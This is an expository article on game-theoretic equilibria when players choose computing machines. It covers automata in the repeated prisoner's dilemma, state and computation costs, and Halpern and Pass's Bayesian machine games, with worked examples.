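# Equilibria in which players choose machines: definitions, computation costs and transfer between games

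## From choosing actions to choosing machines

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In its standard models, a player picks the best plan available, however much calculation it takes to carry out. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have built models that account for this calculation by having each player pick a machine, which takes in the player's information and computes the action. These models need a new definition of equilibrium, the central concept of the theory, and researchers have proposed several that conflict.

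*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates the problem with a one-player game. The player receives a random odd n-bit number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and giving up pays $1. Standard theory treats computation as free, so the only equilibrium is to work out the answer and collect the $2, whether n is 5 or 5 million. That is sensible advice for 5 bits, but for very long numbers most people would take the $1, because finding the answer takes time or hardware worth more than the extra dollar.

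Guessing does not beat the safe dollar for numbers of moderate size. With these stakes, the player would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure, and about 3 in 100 odd numbers of 100 binary digits are prime, so always answering "composite" would be wrong too often. Beyond roughly 2,900 binary digits, primes are so rare that always answering "composite" does beat the safe dollar on average, though the player still does no computing. A more serious objection is that computers test primality quickly. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, use a similar game with different stakes and concede the point in a footnote, where they ask us to imagine a player without a computer.

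In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wanted to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a chooser whose information and computing capacity match those of real organisms. He argued that the definition of rational choice can include limits on computation, just as it can include physical limits such as an animal's top speed. In chess, for example, sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, Simon cut this number to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried.

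Simon's chooser settles for a satisfactory outcome, but the players in machine models still maximise when they choose among machines, which keeps the mathematics of game theory usable. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) acknowledged that such models were somewhat artificial, but preferred analysing them now to waiting for a satisfactory account of how people decide.

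### Strategies and equilibria

A pure strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every situation in which the player may have to act. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, "play rock" is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure strategies, for instance one third to each move.

A list of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their own expected payoff by switching while the others stay put. In rock-paper-scissors the only one has both players mixing in equal thirds, since a player who leaned towards rock would invite paper. An ε-Nash equilibrium is the approximate version, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ,

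Uᵢ(s) ≥ Uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ε,

where U is expected payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Suppose both players choose rock 34 percent of the time and the other two moves 33 percent each. Switching to paper every time wins 34 percent of rounds and loses 33, a gain of 0.01, and no other switch does better. The pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01.

Players often know different things, which a Bayesian game models with types. Chance draws a type for each player from a distribution that everyone knows, each player sees only their own type, and then all players act once. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder's type is what the item is worth to that bidder. The primality game is a Bayesian game with a single player, whose type is the number itself. A strategy in this game is a function that gives an answer for every n-digit odd number, and its expected payoff is its average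 payoff over those numbers.

A tree represents a game with several moves. Each node is a history of the moves so far, each branch is an action, and the endpoints carry the payoffs. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) gives an example. Player 1 secretly picks one of two options and seals the choice in an envelope. Player 2 then picks one of the same two options, after which player 1 either opens the envelope or destroys it. If player 1 opens it and the two picks differ, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −1. In every other case, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 1. When player 2 moves, player 2 cannot tell which of two possible histories occurred. A group of histories that a player cannot tell apart is an information set, and the player's strategy must prescribe the same action at every history in it.

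Much of the early work on machines in games concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, −3 instead of −5 if the other defects). So both players defect and get −3 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

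The same two people now play N rounds, with N known in advance and all past moves visible. No round follows round N, so it is an ordinary one-shot dilemma and both defect. In round N − 1, both players know that they will defect in the last round whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and they defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both defect throughout. Each player's total is −3N, compared with 3N if both always cooperated.

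In every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, both players defect in every round. If an equilibrium included cooperation, there would be a last round in which some player cooperates with positive probability. That player could instead defect in that round and every later one. The switch would gain 2 immediately and lose nothing afterwards, because the opponent was already going to defect in all later rounds. People in experiments still often cooperate, which is one reason the game attracted theorists who study limited computation.

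Another reason is the size of the strategy set. Even a strategy that depends only on the opponent's past moves must specify an action after every possible sequence of them. For 3 rounds that makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations and 2⁷ = 128 strategies. For 100 rounds there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 situations, about 10³⁰. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing the number of strategies in decimal would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. Most of these strategies have no short description, yet the definition of equilibrium treats every one as available to the player.

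### Machines and hard problems

The simplest machine that can play a repeated game is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, an output rule that assigns an action to each state, and a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's last move. Rubinstein shows that two states are enough to play tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. One state outputs "cooperate" and the other outputs "defect". The machine starts in the cooperating state and after each round moves to the state that matches what the opponent just did. An automaton has no memory apart from its states, so a two-state machine cannot count to 100 and therefore cannot cooperate for 99 rounds with a steadily cooperating opponent and then defect in the hundredth.

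A Turing machine also has finitely many states, but it reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Every computer program corresponds to some Turing machine. The machine's running time is the number of steps it takes on a given input, and its memory use is the amount of tape it uses. Its steps may depend on random coin tosses. It may also run forever, so the modeller has to stipulate what counts as its action in that case.

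Computer scientists usually call an algorithm feasible if it runs in polynomial time and infeasible otherwise. Polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵. Trial division, which tests whether a number is prime by trying divisors up to its square root, does not run in polynomial time. For a number with 100 binary digits, the divisors go up to about 10¹⁵, and every two extra digits double that range. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a polynomial-time test for primality in 2004, and randomised tests are faster still.

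Polynomial time describes how running time grows with input size, so it is meaningless for a single game of fixed size. A machine could have the answers to that game built in. Halpern, Pass and Seeman therefore study a computational game, which is a sequence of games with the same players, one for each size n. For example, n may be the length of a cryptographic key.

In cryptography, a function of n is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, meaning that for every constant c, it eventually stays below 1/nᶜ. For example, the chance of guessing a random n-bit key in one try is 1/2ⁿ, which is negligible. The function 1/n¹⁰ shrinks too slowly to be negligible. This definition suits polynomial time because if each guess has a negligible chance of success, a player who makes polynomially many guesses still has only a negligible chance of succeeding.

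A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. A polynomial-time machine can compute f(x) from x, but any polynomial-time machine given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, which is quick, while nobody knows a polynomial-time method for recovering the primes on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, call the existence of such functions a "state-of-the-world" assumption and distinguish it from behavioural assumptions such as "most participants are honest". A game theorist can take a state-of-the-world assumption as given, but behavioural assumptions are awkward because an equilibrium is supposed to predict how participants behave.

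Last comes computational indistinguishability. Take two families of probability distributions, Xₙ and Yₙ, with one pair for each n. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every polynomial-time test D, the gap

|Pr(D(Xₙ) = 1) − Pr(D(Yₙ) = 1)|

is negligible. A securely encrypted 0 and a securely encrypted 1 are different strings, and a player with unlimited time may be able to tell which is which, but to a polynomial-time player they look alike. Cryptographers can therefore replace the sealed envelope in the game above with a coded message, in what they call a commitment scheme. This does something odd to the tree. Player 2 now sees different strings for different choices, so formally the two histories fall into separate information sets, yet a player 2 with limited computing power knows no more than before.

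### The machine as the object of choice

In ordinary game theory a strategy is a function from information to actions, so two procedures that always give the same answer are the same strategy. When players choose machines, the two procedures are different choices and can earn different payoffs. Trial division and the polynomial-time test both solve the primality game perfectly, but a player who has to wait for the answer will prefer the faster one. Halpern and Pass model this with a complexity function, which assigns a number, such as running time, to each machine and input, and they let payoffs depend on that number. A player may then prefer a fast machine to a slow one even if the slow one has better outputs. Some players may care only about being faster than a rival.

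Machines that looked pointless also become worth considering. One such machine checks only whether 3 or 5 divides the number, answers "composite" if either does, and gives up otherwise. Among large odd numbers, 7 in 15 have 3 or 5 as a factor, so this machine earns about 1.47 dollars on average. Under standard theory a player would never choose it, because a full test earns 2 dollars. For someone with a pencil and a forty-digit number, it may well be better than both the full test and giving up at once.

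These models attach no cost to choosing a machine. Rubinstein states that his model covers the cost of operating a rule but not the cost of finding the best one, and Halpern and Pass likewise assume that players already know how every machine performs. This assumption is most plausible for people with long experience of the game.

This theory is easy to confuse with another in which players submit programs. In Tennenholtz's (2004) *Program Equilibrium*, each program can read the text of the others. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can then submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player switches to anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most −3 instead of 3, so the pair is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz extends the construction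 to a wide range of outcomes in other games. The result doesn't depend on computation being difficult, since the programs contain no loops and always halt. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria very brittle, because a stray space in one program is enough to make both defect, and study programs that simulate each other instead. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, drew on both theories by combining readable programs with payoffs that fall as computation takes longer. In the games that follow, a machine takes as input its own player's type and the history of play, including any messages it has received, but never its opponent's code.

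A machine profile lists one machine for each player. One way to define an equilibrium in machine profiles is to limit which machines players may use and otherwise keep Nash's definition. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that bounds on the complexity of strategies, even very large ones, can justify cooperation between players who still strictly maximise their payoffs. In the primality game, a cap on running time too low for a full test would leave the player with only partial checks and the safe dollar.

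On the second view, players may choose any machine, but the resources it uses reduce their payoff. Rubinstein assigned a cost to each state of an automaton, and Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, called the result the "machine game". Halpern and Pass extended the idea to Turing machines and to almost any measure of complexity. A player in the primality game now weighs the cost of the full test against the one dollar it adds, much as most people would.

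The third view grew out of cryptography, where Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) set out to replace a trusted go-between with a protocol that the players run themselves. It allows every polynomial-time machine, subtracts nothing from the payoff for computation, and ignores negligible gains. Halpern and Pass count this work as one more way of limiting the machines, but ignoring negligible gains also changes the definition of equilibrium. Suppose the player must find the prime factors of a huge product instead of testing for primality, with the same three payoffs. If factoring is hard, giving up is about the best a polynomial-time player can do. Trying a few random divisors first does slightly better, however, and each additional try improves the result slightly more. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) describes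 the same difficulty for code-breaking, where no best response exists unless negligible gains are ignored. When they are ignored, giving up is an equilibrium of the factoring game. It is not an equilibrium of the original primality game, because a polynomial-time test exists and giving up forgoes a dollar. In that game, the player should compute the answer for every n under the third view, as in standard theory.

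## First view: limit which machines players may use

People and computers have limited memory, which does not grow during a game even if more memory would earn a higher payoff. The simplest way to model this is to remove every machine that exceeds the limit and keep payoffs and Nash's definition of equilibrium unchanged. Players can then switch only to machines within the limit.

Limiting the machines players may use means the modeller does not have to guess how much a player dislikes computing. If players may use only finite automata with up to a fixed number of states, there are finitely many machines to choose from, so Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies still applies. Limits on running time do not guarantee an equilibrium, and one game with a fixed limit of T steps has none. Neyman, who began this line of work, writes that each way of restricting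 strategies has its pros and cons, and does not argue that this one is better.

### Too few states to count

This is the automaton for tit for tat:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Cooperate | A | B |
| B | Defect | A | B |

Suppose two players use tit for tat for three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier. They cooperate throughout and get 9 each. The next table shows what one player would get from each possible sequence of moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) if the other keeps using tit for tat.

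| Moves | Payoffs by round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| C C C | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| C C D | 3, 3, 5 | 11 |
| C D C | 3, 5, −5 | 3 |
| C D D | 3, 5, −3 | 5 |
| D C C | 5, −5, 3 | 3 |
| D C D | 5, −5, 5 | 5 |
| D D C | 5, −3, −5 | −3 |
| D D D | 5, −3, −3 | −1 |

Only C C D beats 9, and no two-state machine can play it. The opponent cooperates in all three rounds, so the machine receives the same input after round 1 as after round 2. A machine with only one cooperating state must stay in it after round 1 to cooperate in round 2, but then it also stays there after round 2 and never defects. The machine therefore needs three states: two that cooperate, to distinguish round 1 from round 2, and one that defects. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, use the same argument to show that a machine that changes its move only after a run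 of identical inputs, of any length, needs a different state at each step of the run.

Against tit for tat in a game of N rounds, a player gains 2 points by defecting only in the last round, but this takes a machine with N states. Every other departure from cooperation leaves the player at least 4 points worse off. A pair of tit-for-tat machines is therefore an equilibrium if each player's limit is at least 2 states and fewer than N. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents Neyman's result this way. Backward induction starts from the claim that both players will defect in the last round. Both would gain by doing so, but no machine within the limit can cooperate until the last round and then defect.

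The limit can also be too tight to allow cooperation. A one-state machine either always cooperates or always defects, so it cannot punish defection, and the only equilibrium is again constant defection by both players. That outcome remains an equilibrium under any limit, because the best reply to constant defection is constant defection. A limit on states can therefore make cooperation an equilibrium, but not the only one.

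### Automata that can count

Fewer than N states is very few. Seven bits of memory have 128 possible states, enough to count through a 100-round game. The theorem that Neyman published in 1985 covers much larger machines. For any positive integer k, if the number of rounds N is large enough and both players' limits lie between

N^(1/k) and Nᵏ states,

the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies with average payoffs within 1/k of those from full cooperation. Take k = 3 and a million rounds, and assume that a million is large enough. The limits can then be anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁸ states, and each player can average more than 2⅔ per round, against 3 for full cooperation.

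Most machines in that range can count to a million, so something else has to stop them from defecting at the end. The equilibrium does this by making players use their states to handle messages, which leaves too few for counting to the end. In a short opening phase, the players spell out random messages in cooperative and defecting moves, and each has to confirm the other's message. If that goes well, they cooperate for most of the remaining rounds, but if a player gets a message wrong, both defect from then on.

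A simplified version with a separate message channel shows how strong the effect is. Each player has 1,002 states. The opponent opens with one of 1,000 equally likely messages, and the player must repeat it in every round or face defection for the rest of the game. Remembering the messages takes 1,000 states. To defect in the last of 100 rounds after one particular message, a machine needs about 100 states for that message alone, so it can no longer remember about 100 of the others. It gains 2 points with probability 1/1,000, but with probability about 1/10 it receives a message it cannot repeat and loses almost 600 points, 6 in each remaining round.

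Neyman's later results extend this to other two-player games and drop the limit on one of the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the smaller automaton only has to grow with N, but more slowly than exponentially, and the larger one can be any size. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives a version in which both players have at least N states, enough for either to count to the end of the game.

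These theorems also support many outcomes other than cooperation. As N grows, the equilibrium payoffs come close to every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least −3, the payoff from mutual defection. One such pair is 4 and −1, which results if both players cooperate in half the rounds and one exploits the other in the rest. So the model can explain why cooperation is consistent with maximising, but it gives little guidance on what two particular players will do.

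### How large the automata can grow

A strategy for N rounds has to cover 2ᴺ − 1 sequences of the opponent's moves, so a machine with that many states can carry out any strategy and the limit no longer matters. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994) found that cooperation fails at about half that size. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, reports their two bounds. If both players have at least 2^(N−1) states, they defect in every round of every equilibrium. If at least one player has fewer than 2^(cN) states, where

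c = ε / (12(1 + ε)),

then for large enough N there is an equilibrium in which both average more than 3 − ε.

The constant c is small, about 0.0076 for ε = 0.1. This allows about 6 × 10²² states in a game of 10,000 rounds but only about 190 in a game of 1,000. For 100 rounds the formula gives 1.7, so one player would have a single state, and we have seen that such a player cannot sustain cooperation. A hundred rounds is evidently not "large enough" for this ε. The simple counting argument is weaker but works for any N of at least 3, so it is more useful for games of the length people actually play.

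Exponential size matters in zero-sum games too. In matching pennies, one player wins when two coins show the same side and the other wins when they differ. A player whose machine has n states can choose a random sequence of n moves and repeat it forever. There are 2ⁿ such sequences, and Ben-Porath proved that an opponent has no long-run advantage unless its machine's number of states is exponential in n. Neyman shows that a large enough exponential does give the opponent an advantage, because its machine can test guesses about the repeated sequence until one is right and win from then on.

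### Limits on recall

A player may also be limited to remembering the last κ rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) adopts this restriction because many AI agents in practice choose their actions based on a bounded window of recent interaction. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each round has four possible outcomes, such a player is equivalent to an automaton with 1 + 4 + … + 4^κ memory states, which is more than 10³⁰ for κ = 50.

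Even so, this player cannot count to 100. After 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, every later round looks the same, so the player cannot cooperate through round 99 and then defect. Tit for tat is an equilibrium whenever players remember between 1 and N − 2 rounds. An automaton built to count can exploit the last round with a hundred states, so the number of states is a poor guide to whether a player can do so.

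Extra memory is valuable here because the players know when the game ends. Against tit for tat, which remembers one round, the best reply in an N-round game needs N − 1 rounds of memory. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) studies games that have no fixed last round and in which the situation changes with play. In these games, if the other players remember at most K rounds, a player can respond optimally by remembering K rounds too, and an equilibrium exists for every finite K. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) describes progress in reducing the memory needed for near-optimal play when the goal is a high long-run average payoff. Earlier strategies used a number of memory states that grew in proportion to the number of rounds. For one class of games, later researchers reduced this to a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

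### Turing machines

A Turing machine can keep its count on the tape, where a number up to 1,000 takes ten binary digits. Megiddo and Wigderson (1986), in *On Play by Means of Computing Machines*, asked whether players who use such machines can still cooperate in a finitely repeated game. If size is unlimited, a Turing machine can easily work out the best reply to another. If size is limited, and under a further hypothesis, approximate cooperation is again possible. Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, also cite a result by Lacôte (2005), who measured a strategy by the length of its shortest program and found that players can sustain cooperation if and only if one player's program is much shorter than the number of rounds. In a 1,000-round game, a program much shorter than 1,000 bits still has ample room for a ten-digit counter, so, as with large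 automata, players can cooperate even if they can count the rounds.

Chen and colleagues limit running time and memory instead of program size. They show that finding the best reply to a polynomial-time opponent is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. In their proof, the opponent has a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and reads the player's first n moves as values for them. The opponent cooperates from then on if those values make the formula true, and defects otherwise, so playing well requires finding values that make it true. A simple machine can play the right moves, since it only has to store them, but a polynomial-time player may be unable to find that machine. This is awkward for the whole approach, which limits the machine but not the person who picks it.

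A player can find the best reply to a memory-limited opponent using a polynomial amount of memory. But under a conjecture about memory-limited computation that Chen and colleagues consider reasonable, the machine that plays this reply must sometimes be larger than the opponent's by more than any constant factor. Two players with the same memory limit may therefore both be unable to play their best replies to each other, although each does as well as the limit allows.

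The equilibria of infinitely repeated games also depend on how much computation the limit allows. For example, allowing machines n² steps after a history of length n gives different equilibria from allowing n³. Chen and colleagues construct a machine that lets its opponent choose in the first round between an easy game with a modest payoff and a quiz with a higher one. In the quiz, the opponent answers hard problems through its moves, and the machine defects forever after one wrong answer. No machine can pass the quiz in n² steps, so the opponent chooses the easy game and the two machines form an equilibrium. But some machine can pass with n³ steps and earn the higher payoff, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium. Other equilibria exist only under the n³ limit, because they need machines that the n² limit excludes.

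### Memorised patterns and free computation

Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that automata in these models usually cooperate because a complicated pattern of play uses up their memory. Such a pattern is fragile, since one garbled move can trigger punishment. Halpern and Pass likewise find these strategies implausible as an account of why people cooperate. Two people in an experiment seem unlikely to open with coded messages to use up each other's memory. Tit for tat avoids this problem, but it is an equilibrium only among players who cannot count to N, which most people can do when N is as small as ten.

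Mor and Rosenschein offer a replacement in which counting takes time. Their game lasts for N ticks of a clock, and if a player is still computing when the clock ticks, neither player scores in that tick. The players learn N only when the game begins, so they cannot build it into their machines. Each cooperates as long as the other did so in the previous tick, and otherwise defects for good. A player can check the other's last move within one tick but cannot also check whether the game is about to end, so a player who wants to defect at the last moment misses a tick, and the opponent starts defecting. The players do not have to memorise anything, but the result depends on their being too slow to compare two numbers of about log₂ N binary digits in one tick. For a thousand ticks, the numbers have about ten digits, which a computer can easily compare.

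A fixed limit also implies that computation below it doesn't reduce a player's payoff and that computation above it is impossible. That fits a chip whose owner has already paid for the memory, but people seem to find each extra step of a calculation a little more tiresome than the last. A defender can reply that the exact limit often makes little difference. Neyman's theorem holds across an enormous range of machine sizes, which matters because nobody knows how many states a person has. This reply works for cooperation in long games but fails in other cases, such as the quiz example.

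The assumption that states carry no penalty matters even in the simplest case. When two tit-for-tat machines meet, neither ever enters its defecting state, and each player keeps that state only as a threat. Muhammad and Joseph consider a similar pair in the infinitely repeated game, where each machine cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. They point out that if every state carries even a tiny penalty, either player does better with a one-state machine that always cooperates, so the pair is no longer an equilibrium.

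## Second view: charge players for computation

The simplest way to charge for computation is a fee on every state of an automaton. In Rubinstein's 1986 model, two players choose automata to play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each pays a fee per round for every state in their automaton, used or unused. The fee is so small that players first compare automata by long-run average payoff and count states only to break ties. They would therefore add a million states to raise their average slightly, but they drop any state that doesn't affect it.

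Without the fee, restricting players to automata changes little. In the chapter *Complexity Considerations* of his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), Rubinstein describes players who repeat an agreed pattern of moves and defect forever if the other player departs from it. With the payoffs used earlier, this is an equilibrium for any repeating pattern that gives each player an average of at least −3.

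As we have seen, a fee on states rules out tit for tat and similar machines, because neither player ever uses the punishing state. Cooperation can survive if both players use that state at the start, as this machine does:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (start) | Defect | P | A |
| A | Cooperate | A | P |

When two of these machines play each other, both defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on, so each averages 3 in the long run. A player who switches to constant cooperation leaves the opponent in state P and gets −5 in every round. A player who switches to constant defection alternates between −3 and 5, an average of 1. These are the only one-state machines, and no larger machine averages more than 3, so the pair is an equilibrium.

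After round 1, however, neither player needs state P. Rubinstein's 1986 paper requires each machine to remain the best choice at every stage of play, so players may drop states they no longer need, and either player would drop P. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and abilities that decay without regular use.

Under this stricter definition, the players never reach the payoffs of full cooperation. They either defect forever or take turns cooperating. For example, player 1 can defect in odd rounds and cooperate in even ones while player 2 does the reverse, so each averages 0. Rubinstein describes this as an exchange of gifts. A player who does not receive a gift on time keeps defecting until it comes. This threat needs no extra state, because the player is already in a defecting state when expecting a gift.

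### Why so few equilibria survive

Rubinstein and Abreu let players choose a machine once, before the game starts, and worked out which average payoffs are then possible. Each lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. Either the players mix rounds of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which gives both the same average, or exactly one of them cooperates in each round, which makes their averages add up to zero. The averages 4 and −1, which players with limited automata can reach in long finite games, are on neither diagonal.

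A cycle of four rounds shows why. Both players cooperate in the first two, only player 2 defects in the third, and only player 1 defects in the fourth. Player 1 can use player 2's defection as the signal to defect next, instead of using three states to count its own three rounds of cooperation. Replacing those three states with one that cooperates until player 2 defects saves two states and leaves the play unchanged. Rubinstein compares this to two paratroopers who have to jump after counts of 100 and 101, where the second can stop counting and follow the first.

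In equilibrium, whenever one player's move is the same in two rounds, the other player's move is also the same in those two rounds. This rules out most patterns of play, even though the fee is too small to outweigh any gain in average payoff. Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity".

The result depends heavily on what the modeller counts. An exercise in *Complexity Considerations*, based on work by Banks and Sundaram, adds a fee for each transition between states, which players consider after the number of states. Constant defection is then the only equilibrium left in the prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that if players are charged for memory and may choose their automata at random, all the payoffs that the fee had ruled out become equilibrium payoffs again.

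| What players pay for | Average payoffs possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any feasible pair with at least −3 each |
| States, with one choice of machine at the start | Pairs on the two diagonals, with at least −3 each |
| States, which players may drop during play | −3 each, or pairs that add up to zero |
| States, then transitions | −3 each |
| Memory, with random choice of automaton | Any feasible pair with at least −3 each |

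Rubinstein regards this sensitivity as a merit because the measure of complexity adds information about what the players find difficult. That is reasonable if someone has this information, but Rubinstein calls counting states a naive measure, and the model does not determine whether transitions should count too.

### Computing steps as moves

Rubinstein's fee is for maintaining a machine, not for the work it does. A player pays the same for a state the machine enters in every round as for one it never enters. *An Approach to Bounded Rationality* (Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, 2007) instead attaches a cost to each strategy of a game, with no extra cost for randomising among strategies.

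Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, treat each step of computation as a move in the game. Two players, such as delivery companies planning their routes, each face a problem too hard to solve exactly, and they might do better by combining their problems. Until a deadline, each company can work on its own routes, the other's routes, or a joint plan. They then decide whether to adopt the joint plan and how to divide what it saves. Working on the rival's routes can benefit a company because the cost of the rival's best plan so far affects the smallest share of the savings the rival will accept.

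Each player has statistics on how solutions tend to improve with more computing, given the problem and the results so far. A strategy specifies what to compute next after every possible result and what to do at the deadline. In the journal version, *Bargaining with limited computation* (2001), Larson and Sandholm call an equilibrium in such strategies a deliberation equilibrium. In *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, they later applied the idea to auctions where bidders must work out what an item is worth to them before they can bid sensibly.

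Under a deadline, the cost of a computation step is whatever else the player could have computed in that time. This measure of cost suits problems in which the player can stop at any moment and use the best solution found so far. In Rubinstein's model, the player instead chooses a machine at the start, and that choice determines everything the player does afterwards.

### The Bayesian machine game

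Halpern and Pass keep the single choice at the start but replace automata with Turing machines, and they let the charge depend on the input. Their Bayesian machine game has these parts:

- players 1 to m;
- a set of Turing machines from which the players choose;
- a set T of type profiles t = (t₁, …, tₘ, tₘ₊₁), in which every type is a string of 0s and 1s and the last one belongs to nature;
- a probability distribution Pr on T, which all players know;
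- a complexity function Cᵢ for each player i;
- a utility function uᵢ for each player i.

Chance draws the types. Player i's machine Mᵢ receives the type tᵢ and an endless string rᵢ of fair coin tosses, and its output is the player's action:

aᵢ = Mᵢ(tᵢ; rᵢ).

If the machine never halts, a fixed special symbol counts as its action. The complexity function then assigns a whole number to the run,

cᵢ = Cᵢ(Mᵢ, tᵢ; rᵢ),

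which may stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or a combination of these. It depends only on the machine, the part of the type that the machine reads and the coin tosses that it uses. A machine that stops after the first digit of its input therefore need not cost more when the input is longer.

Player i's payoff is uᵢ(t, a, c), where t, a and c list everyone's types, actions and complexities. This may be the ordinary payoff minus cᵢ, or it may shrink as running time grows, as in Fortnow's model. If complexity is the number of states, the charge is the same as Rubinstein's. An earlier version, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008), gave complexity 0 only to a machine that does nothing. The 2014 definition drops this rule.

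The expected utility of a machine profile M = (M₁, …, Mₘ) is the average payoff over types and coin tosses:

Uᵢ(M) = E[uᵢ(t, a, c)].

Machine Mᵢ is a best response to the other players' machines M₋ᵢ if, for every machine M′ᵢ in the set,

Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(M′ᵢ, M₋ᵢ).

A machine-game equilibrium is a profile in which every player's machine is a best response to the others. As in a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching, but utilities now include the charge for computation, both for the current machine and for any alternative. The approximate version, as in ordinary games, requires only that no player can gain more than ε by switching.

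### A worked case with 100-bit numbers

Halpern and Pass apply the definition to the primality game, where the player's type is a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. There are 2⁹⁹ such numbers (about 6 × 10²⁹), and 100 bits are enough to identify each one. As before, a correct answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000 and giving up earns 1. Running for less than 2 units of time doesn't change the payoff, and running for longer subtracts 2. A machine that always gives the same output takes 1 unit, while every primality test takes more than 2.

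Since about 3 in 100 of these numbers are prime, the obvious machines compare as follows:

| Machine | Average payoff before the charge | Charge | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full primality test | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always "composite" | about −27 | 0 | about −27 |
| Always "prime" | about −971 | 0 | about −971 |
| Always give up | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Giving up is the best response only because the charge for a long run is 2. If the charge were 0.50, the player would earn 1.50 from the full test and should use it.

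Suppose the number is prime. The machine that always answers "prime" would earn 2 on this input at no charge, so giving up is the best response on average but not for this particular number. This cannot happen in an ordinary Bayesian game, because the player could change the strategy for that type alone and do better overall. In the machine game, a machine that answers "prime" for one stored number and otherwise gives up has to compare its input with the stored number. When they match, it has to read every digit, which costs 2 and leaves it with 0.

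The result depends on the player choosing one machine for all types, as the 2014 definition requires. In a short 2011 summary of their theory, Halpern and Pass instead let a player choose a separate machine for each type. Taken literally, that would let the player earn 2 every time without computing anything, by assigning to each prime the machine that always answers "prime" and to each composite the machine that always answers "composite".

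The idea of a best response to a particular number is also odd, because a player who knows that response must already know whether the number is prime. Halpern and Pass suggest representing a player who does not know by giving nature's type two possible values. The number counts as prime under one value and composite under the other, and the probabilities of the two values match the player's confidence. One of the values is mathematically impossible, but the player cannot tell which.

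### Other departures from ordinary equilibrium

Randomised equilibria can be strict in a machine game, meaning that every alternative gives a player a lower payoff, but they cannot be strict in an ordinary game. In the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, where players choose each move a third of the time, each move does equally well on its own, so a player has no reason to prefer the mixture. Aumann and others have criticised randomised equilibria for this. Halpern and Pass change the primality game so that running time lowers a player's payoff only beyond some limit T. Randomised tests run faster than deterministic ones, so for a suitable T a randomised test might finish within the limit when every deterministic test takes too long.

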